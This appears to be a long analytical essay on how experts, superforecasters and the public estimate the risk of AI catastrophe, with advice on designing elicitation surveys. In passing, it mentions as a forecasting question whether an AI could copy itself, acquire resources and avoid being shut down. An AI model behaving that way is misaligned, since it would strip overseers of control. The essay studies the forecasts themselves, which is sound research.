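The first figure comes from a Yahoo News and YouGov survey that SmarterArticles describes, the second from The Argument and the last from Quinnipiac. The mid-September figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The share seems to more than double from June to September, but it also seems to halve from October to June, when nothing had happened to reassure people on that scale. The four polls asked different questions, and The Argument's covered only registered voters. A "moderate risk" could be 5%, which few people would call "likely", and concern isn't a probability.

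People who build AI have warned that it may kill everyone within a decade. No pollster appears to have published results for the same question about probability from just before and just after these warnings. Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that a danger seems more likely when it feels nearer, because the warnings both make the danger feel nearer and give the public new evidence about how large it is.

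## Why expert groups disagree about long-range AI catastrophe

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid people who disagreed about AI to try to persuade each other. Participants wrote more than five million words about AI and other dangers, and teammates voted on whose comments should win cash prizes. At the end, the median AI expert still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

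### The size of the gap

Hadshar reports both groups' forecasts for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome and date | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |
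| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 | 9.9 |

For later dates, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts grows in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. Ezra Karger, who led the research, explained why both measures matter in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. An official who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do should care about the ratio, because eight times the probability means eight times the expected damage. An official who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% should care about percentage points, because the experts' 12% exceeds that limit and the superforecasters' 2.13% does not.

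The debate may have narrowed the gap a little. In private forecasts at the start, the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a 6% probability and the superforecasters gave it 0.5%. The difference later fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, though the ratio only fell from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't put much weight on this, partly because news during the tournament could have moved the experts. Many experts also quit. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

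The quality of the discussion varied. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Some participants later complained that comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback.

The same institute tried again in April and May 2023 to see whether better conversations would bring the groups together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the worried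 group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 only fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A lack of time or understanding therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement in the tournament.

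### Forecasts that nobody will check

Someone who puts a risk at 3% should usually lower their estimate after learning that an equally careful person has looked at the same evidence and put it at 0.4%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the lack of movement in participants' estimates would be puzzling if participants had reasoned this way. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. Forecasters will probably die before their forecasts about 2100 can be checked, whereas a bad forecast of next year's AI test scores will embarrass them next year.

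The tournament's rewards had the same weakness. The organisers set aside money for bonuses for accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they paid participants for predicting what other participants would say, so people earned nothing for the accuracy of their own forecasts about 2100, which the table shows.

Findings from Karger and colleagues support this explanation. The participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. The third of participants who were most worried about AI and the third who were least worried rarely had very different median forecasts on short-range questions.

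However, people can agree about the near future and disagree about the distant future without being biased. If one forecaster expects something to grow by 5% a year and another expects 8%, their forecasts for two years from now will differ by only 6%, but their forecasts for 78 years from now, the time from 2022 to 2100, will differ ninefold. Karger similarly says that it is hard to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve.

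If the lack of feedback lets worried people exaggerate a distant danger, it also lets sceptics dismiss one. Only the catastrophe itself is likely to prove before 2100 that 0.38% was too low. The theory can therefore help explain why the disagreement lasts, but it gives no reason to think that the higher number is the wrong one.

The finding about overestimating others' worry may also have a more ordinary explanation. People who work among colleagues who fear AI may assume that other well-informed people fear it too. Misjudging other people's views in this way would not show that they are wrong about AI.

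Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the fifth of AI experts who were best at this, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

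### What happens after advanced AI arrives

The two groups might disagree because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. In the tournament, the experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Karger was more struck by how close these dates were than by the difference between them.

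The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about AI's effect on the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone who expects AI to write bestsellers but not to transform the economy probably imagines companies and governments adopting it slowly, which would leave more time to notice and fix problems.

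After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, and defined it in two ways. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or something just as transformative. Transformative AI counted as having arrived in a year when world output was more than 15% above its previous peak.

| Assumption | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
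|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

These are median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from respondents to the later survey, who included only about 20 AI experts. The groups' estimates were closer in relative terms when they made the same assumption about progress, but they still disagreed.

However, Hadshar labels all these figures as extinction from AI, but the question about AGI, as Hadshar quotes it, asked only for the probability of "human extinction". The figures on the AGI row are the same as those given for extinction from all causes in the main tournament, which were 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts across all fields. Some participants may therefore have included nuclear war and pandemics in their answers about AGI, and assuming AGI may have changed their view of AI less than the table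 suggests.

The 2023 project gives better evidence that the groups disagree about what powerful AI would do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

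Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought about the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Worried participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as Carlsmith's, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

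The project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says the sceptics would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but gave it only about a 1% chance. If it didn't happen, a coherent estimate would be (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99, or about 0.09%. They were therefore 99% sure that the answer would hardly change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average, though an unexpected discovery could close much more.

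### Who becomes an expert

People who think AI might kill everyone have a stronger reason than most to study that risk. If many of them join the field for that reason, its experts will be more worried than average even if they learn nothing alarming from studying AI.

The organisers chose participants from about 500 applicants, so the tournament's experts weren't a random sample of people who work on these dangers. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 project, the worried participants came through referrals from that movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and promotes work on AI risk.

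Selection can also work in the other direction. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Those who did may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

The same pattern appears outside AI. Nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear war by 2100 a probability of 0.5%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. People who study a danger may learn things that others miss, or people who fear a danger may choose to study it. But selection into AI safety can't explain all the concern about AI. The 2023 AI Impacts survey invited people because they had published AI research, whether or not they had shown interest in safety, and their median estimate was still 5%.

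Experts also influence each other after they join a field. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as evidence that their peers had learned something, but following their peers could also be conformity.

### Whether distance could explain the gap

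Both groups forecast the same event by the same date, so psychological distance can explain their disagreement only if 2100 or an AI catastrophe felt closer to one group than to the other. That is possible, since an AI researcher might find it easier than someone outside the field to picture a system escaping control. But neither the tournament nor the 2023 project appears to have measured how close the danger felt.

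Both groups put the risk of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other causes beyond human control at about 0.004%. An asteroid impact is as far away in time as an AI catastrophe, would harm the same strangers, and is even less likely in the experts' view. If distance alone made the groups disagree, they should have disagreed about asteroids too. Karger suggests that they agreed because scientists can estimate how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. There is no such record for AI, so forecasters have to rely much more on their theories.

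The sceptics also didn't dismiss danger in the far future. When asked in the 2023 project about the next thousand years, they gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very unhappy. The worried group gave 40%. The question covered milder outcomes as well as a much longer period, so some of the agreement comes from the broader definition. Still, someone who gives 0.12% for this century and 30% for the next thousand years seems able to take a remote danger seriously.

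### The questions that have been resolved

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
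|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1.

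The experts' optimism about technology was less helpful on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. Perhaps people tend to join a field because they expect it to change the world, and in AI that expectation happened to make their forecasts better.

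Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The people with the most accurate short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' later dates for AI, but they don't settle how dangerous AI will be once it arrives.

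A later group of forecasters did much better on AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They greatly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. People can evidently be very worried about AI and still forecast its near future well. But those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results again did not show whose long-range views were better.

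### Asking researchers about extinction

Some researchers think the AI Impacts surveys make the field look more worried than it is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some questions asked people to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, and that respondents were guessing instead of carefully analysing the risks. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

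Assuming HLMI doesn't seem to have raised the answers. The question that assumed it asked how good or bad the outcome would be, and its mean for "extremely bad" was lower than the mean for the broadest question about extinction, which didn't assume HLMI. Specifying how extinction would happen, as van Erven wanted, might not have lowered the answers either, since the version that named loss of control had a slightly higher mean.

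Dietterich's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Researchers who are asked about extinction learn that someone considers it a serious possibility, and they think about it when they otherwise might not have. When O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) let researchers raise concerns in their own words, few mentioned existential risk.

The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of widespread misinformation may well write about misinformation in response to an open question. Members of the public also mention AI much less often when pollsters ask them to name likely causes of extinction than when asked about AI directly. An open question shows what people think of first, and someone may think of extinction last and still believe it has a 5% chance of happening. But the open answers suggest that a typical AI researcher doesn't often worry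 about extinction, even if the median researcher gives it a 5% chance when asked.

Katja Grace defends the AI Impacts surveys mainly against the charge that worried people were more likely to respond. In its FAQ, AI Impacts notes that O'Donovan's survey had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than its own, but a response rate of 4% compared with 15%. The AI Impacts invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median answer to that question would still be 5%.

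That calculation leaves out people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and answered none. About 15% of those who opened the survey did this. If all of them would have given lower answers than everyone who responded, the true median would be the answer now at the 41st percentile, which would be 5% or somewhat lower. Grace thinks the real effect is much smaller, because many of these people had probably left before extinction first came up on the third page.

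Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior people were more likely to respond, and points out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Grace's evidence that few people dropped out doesn't address either point.

Her best evidence against selection bias is the 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. But these respondents are also the most likely to be swayed by the question itself, so it doesn't address Dietterich's objection. AI Impacts could test his objection by asking a random half of respondents an open question about AI's risks and a general question about the chance of disaster before any question mentions extinction.

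Grace makes a more modest case for asking about extinction at all. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

### As advanced AI has come closer

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of extinction risk barely changed. The median answer to the broadest extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. If dangers seem greater when they feel nearer, researchers should have become more worried.

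This is weak evidence against an effect of distance. Respondents tend to answer 5%, so the median can stay there while many people become slightly more worried. The 2022 mean comes from only about 150 people, so the comparison could easily miss a change of less than about four percentage points. The survey also expanded from two publication venues to six, so the 2023 results come largely from different people. The release of ChatGPT could also have hidden an effect. It made advanced AI seem closer, but the attention that followed reassured some people, as it did in the 2023 project. Researchers who forecast an earlier date may not have felt any closer to a catastrophe.

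Comparing people with different timelines at the same moment avoids some of these problems. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for AGI was 2033. The organisers had gathered people who work on these dangers, so the 25% shouldn't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the correlation could be due to chance.

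Following the same people over time is better still, and the Forecasting Research Institute does this with its monthly panel, LEAP. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups halved in nine months, without any tournament to persuade them. The superforecasters now also expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. But the scale measures how much AI will change society, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about whether AI will kill them.

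The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts from LEAP, made in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters take some dangers from AI seriously, so their disagreement with the experts in 2022 may have been mostly about the most extreme outcomes.

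The panel's experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's figure came from 30 people who study AI, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is more useful, because the same panel answered both. Answering both may have encouraged people to make the numbers different, but they also gave a good reason for the difference: rapid progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

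Under the AI Futures Project's shortened timelines, AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Forecasters who accept that date should probably raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, even if 2027 feels no closer to them than 2047, because the world is in more danger with one year to prepare than with twenty.

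## How to design an elicitation that detects and reduces these effects

Suppose a government asks 200 AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They will disagree because they hold different views about AI, and better questions won't change that. But the government can find out how much the answers depend on the way it asks, and reduce that dependence before anyone uses the estimates.

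For decades, engineers, doctors and ecologists who lack data have used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. Most of the evidence for the steps below comes from those fields, because almost nobody has tested them on judgments of AI catastrophe.

| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Define the outcome and its threshold | People answer about different events |
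| Ask about several dates | People ignore the length of the period |
| Randomise wording, order and format | One version of the question shifts everyone's answers |
| Ask for the whole and its parts | Naming routes raises the total, and people forget routes that nobody names |
| Show people their inconsistencies and let them revise | People make slips and misread questions |
| Record reasons | Misreadings look like real disagreements |
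| Combine answers by a rule chosen in advance | The analyst can pick a rule that gives a convenient result |
| Report the result for every version | A single number hides the effect of wording |

### The outcome and its dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good model for defining an outcome. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) relies on its questions about pandemics. For one of them, forecasters estimated the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Two people with the same beliefs should give the same answers to a question that specific. For AI, the government could ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. It could ask about permanent disempowerment separately, so that respondents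 don't have to decide whether it is as bad as extinction.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends that two independent specialists check the wording of the questions. This helps but doesn't catch every problem. For a study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) had the agencies that collected the data review 14 questions, but two still turned out to be ambiguous after people had answered them.

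Asking about several dates reveals probabilities that fall over time and lets an analyst calculate the implied yearly risk. Asking about a comparison event whose yearly risk has little reason to change also helps. The tournament did this for pandemics by asking about natural pathogens as well as engineered ones. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, the yearly risk from natural pathogens was about 0.06% both before and after 2030. The yearly risk from engineered pathogens doubled, from 0.03% before 2030 to 0.06% between 2031 and 2050. If a later date alone made people give a higher yearly risk, both should have risen.

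### Several versions of the same question

The government could randomly vary three things: whether researchers answer in percentages or as "1 in X", whether the question says "by 2050" or "within 24 years", and whether questions about AI progress come before or after the one about catastrophe. That makes eight versions, with 25 researchers each. Each comparison can still use the whole panel, since, for example, 100 people answer in percentages and 100 as "1 in X". The design works less well if the effects depend on one another, for example if "within 24 years" matters only to people who answer as "1 in X", because groups of 25 are too small to show that.

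Randomising the question wording is the best-supported step in the list. AI Impacts discovered this way that two ways of asking for the same date gave answers 17 years apart. Randomisation can detect an effect but can't show which wording is better. The government should also ask respondents how distant the event seemed, since the date wording might change that.

Each researcher should see only one version at first. Jiang and colleagues warn that experts who estimate two related quantities tend to anchor one on the other, and someone who has just written "5%" will probably write "1 in 20" next.

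The panel can answer online, which makes random assignment easy. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, compared an online survey with face-to-face interviews and found no significant differences where the two were directly comparable. Her participants were student volunteers, though, and busy researchers may take less care without an interviewer.

### The whole and its parts

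Half of the panel could estimate the total chance of an AI catastrophe, and the other half could estimate the chance of each route, such as loss of control, terrorism, war and "any other route", before estimating the total. A higher total in the second group would be a sign of unpacking.

The arithmetic depends on whether routes can overlap. If they can, and the list covers everything, a coherent total must satisfy

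largest part ≤ total ≤ sum of the parts

Someone who gives the four routes 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% can therefore coherently give any total between 4% and 10%. That range is too wide to catch many mistakes. It is better to ask for the chance that each route is the *main* cause of a catastrophe. Only one route can be the main cause, so the four answers have to add up to the total.

Each part should have its own answer scale. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) asked two cancer specialists to mark several probabilities on one line, and the specialists tended to space their marks neatly. A researcher who marks four routes to catastrophe on one line could easily do the same.

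### A second round

Once everyone has answered, a program can show each researcher any contradictions in their own answers. Karger and colleagues recommend checking answers for logical coherence, especially for events with probabilities near zero, where even careful people can be erratic and won't soon see an outcome that shows their error. They give the example of a person who thinks a war somewhere in the world is less likely than a war in a particular region.

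If a researcher's total is, say, 5% but the parts add up to 9%, the program should point out the conflict without suggesting which number to change. Listing the parts may have reminded the researcher of something they had missed, or it may have inflated their estimates. Automatically scaling the parts down to 5% would assume the second explanation.

This is also the time to show people the version they didn't see. A researcher who wrote "1 in 10,000" can see that answer written as 0.01%, alongside the median from the percentage group, and decide whether to change it. The government should keep the original answers too, because the revised ones no longer measure the framing effect.

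The idea of a second round comes from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant. Experts look into the question, give a private estimate, discuss the results, and then give a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, kept scores anonymous and didn't seek consensus, to stop peer pressure from distorting judgments.

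Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 76 people, of whom 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Participants caught some large slips through the discussion. One had estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish in each two-minute survey of a reef, then realised that 0.6 was a better answer. The true figure was 0.14.

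The gains for groups were smaller. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but only slightly, and a typical group's revisions improved its estimate about as often as they made it worse. The study also had no control group that revised without discussion, so people may have improved just by reconsidering their estimates. Still, a second look takes little effort and seems more likely to remove errors than to add them.

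Discussion groups should include people who saw different versions of the question. If everyone in a group answered in percentages, the members are unlikely to wonder whether that format made their estimates similar.

### Reasons

Asking people to explain their answers in a sentence or two can show whether they understood the question. For example, a researcher who answered AI Impacts' question about loss of control and wrote "if we can't control them, extinction is quite likely" would have shown that they misread it.

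It is less clear that experts who give better reasons should get more weight. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) examined predictions about whether 25 social science findings would replicate. People who gave a larger number of distinct reasons were more accurate on average. But when the researchers gave those people's estimates more weight, the combined forecasts did relatively badly on the main measure of accuracy. Participants had talked face to face and may not have written down all their reasons.

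### Four ways to reach one answer

| Protocol | How experts interact | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous rounds with feedback | Usually the median of the last round |
| Sheffield framework | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on a probability distribution |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | An analyst combines the second estimates |
| Cooke's method | No interaction needed | An average weighted by performance on questions with known answers |

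In the Sheffield framework, experts write down their own judgments, discuss them, and then agree on what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone. This suits a panel that needs to explain its conclusion. But a confident speaker can sway the result, and a group that sees only one version of the question may agree on an answer that depends on the wording. The framework also doesn't require questions with known answers, so using it rarely produces a record of its accuracy.

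Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, does produce such a record. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains how it usually works. An expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each of a set of "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert can expect about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. A statistical test measures how far the expert's results depart from this pattern. The expert's weight is the resulting score multiplied by a second score, which is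 higher for narrower ranges.

Cooke's weights have usually beaten equal weights, but early tests favored them unfairly. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights did better in 44 of 45 cases. The researchers had scored both methods on the same questions, and with the same formula, that they used to set Cooke's weights. Colson and Cooke report a similar result from the same kind of test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, with Cooke's weights doing better in 32 of 33 studies.

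A fairer test sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the weighted forecasts on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies, and performance-weighted forecasts scored better than equally weighted ones in 42. This is strong evidence that some experts are better at this kind of forecasting than others. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated. Someone preparing for a catastrophe may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

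Credentials are a poor substitute for seed questions. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on their own.

### Why known answers are scarce for catastrophe

Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to write seed questions about. Questions about other rare disasters would test a different kind of knowledge, and we would need a great many of them. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 37% chance that none happens (0.99¹⁰⁰). It would take about 300 questions to bring this below 5%.

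Hanea and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities in general. An expert's range for next year's oil price reveals a lot about their skill, because the price can fall anywhere inside or outside it, but a 20% chance can be checked only against whether the event happened. Measuring skill therefore takes far more questions about probabilities than about quantities, and organisers often leave seed questions out to avoid tiring people.

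The government could test experts with near-term questions about AI, such as next year's test scores and spending on data centres. But the answers tend to be correlated, so a careful expert may get ten questions wrong because language models improved faster than expected. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, Cooke's usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because if every pair has a remaining correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

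Forecasting AI progress perfectly would not show that someone understands catastrophe. In the tournament, people with the best short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than others. Weighting panelists equally is therefore the sensible default here. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that equal weights also avoid the uncertainty of choosing weights.

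### Forecasts about 2100

Researchers can use reciprocal scoring to reward long-range forecasts and give feedback within days, before anyone knows the outcome. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't communicate, the easiest way to predict another careful team's forecast is to work out the best answer.

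*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but those teams could check their thinking against events that unfolded roughly as expected. When forecasting AI in 2100, both teams may share the same misconception and still score well by correctly predicting each other's forecasts.

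Reciprocal scoring doesn't remove framing effects, because two teams that read the same wording will each expect the other to be influenced by it. A useful variation is to ask people who answered in percentages to predict the median answer of those who answered in odds. If they predict no difference but the medians differ greatly, they probably didn't realise how much the format affected their answers.

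Conditional trees connect a distant outcome to events that people will see sooner. In an example from Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal, the tree starts with whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then asks whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and ends with an existential catastrophe by 2070. Using their illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is

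- (0.45 × 20%) + (0.55 × 8%) = 13.4% if AI passes the test
- (0.10 × 5%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 1.4% if it doesn't

AI can already do much harder programming than this, so a panel today would need a different first question.

A good first question should change people's forecasts and bring them closer together. Karger and colleagues measure this with an evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |M₁ − M₀| / [(S₁ + S₀) / 2]

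M₁ and M₀ are the average forecasts of catastrophe if the early event does and doesn't happen, and S₁ and S₀ are the standard deviations of those forecasts. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the averages are 13.4% and 1.4%, and the standard deviations are 5 and 1 percentage points, the difference between the averages is 12 points and the mean standard deviation is 3, so the ratio is 4. An unrelated event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, would have a ratio near zero.

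A question with a high ratio is still of little use if almost everyone already knows the answer. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it would rarely teach anyone anything. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but is weaker evidence about extinction. The best questions are about events somewhere between these two.

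Simple near-term indicators need less structure than a tree. Organisers pick several early signs that each relate to the long-range outcome but not closely to one another, and see who predicts them well. This partly avoids the problem with related seed questions, but somebody still has to judge whether the signs matter. Karger and colleagues call their own estimates of how much these methods would help "guesswork".

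Trees also break an event into named steps, which can itself change the estimate. The government should compare the tree's total with a direct estimate from people who haven't seen the tree.

### Very small probabilities

*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* concludes that expert judgment, statistical models, Delphi and prediction markets all have fundamental weaknesses in forecasting rare events. Better answer formats won't fix those weaknesses, but they can let people express what they believe.

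Asking forecasters for precise numbers seems to be worthwhile. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research by Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, who found that forecasts lose accuracy when people have to use words or a few broad categories. Friedman says the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

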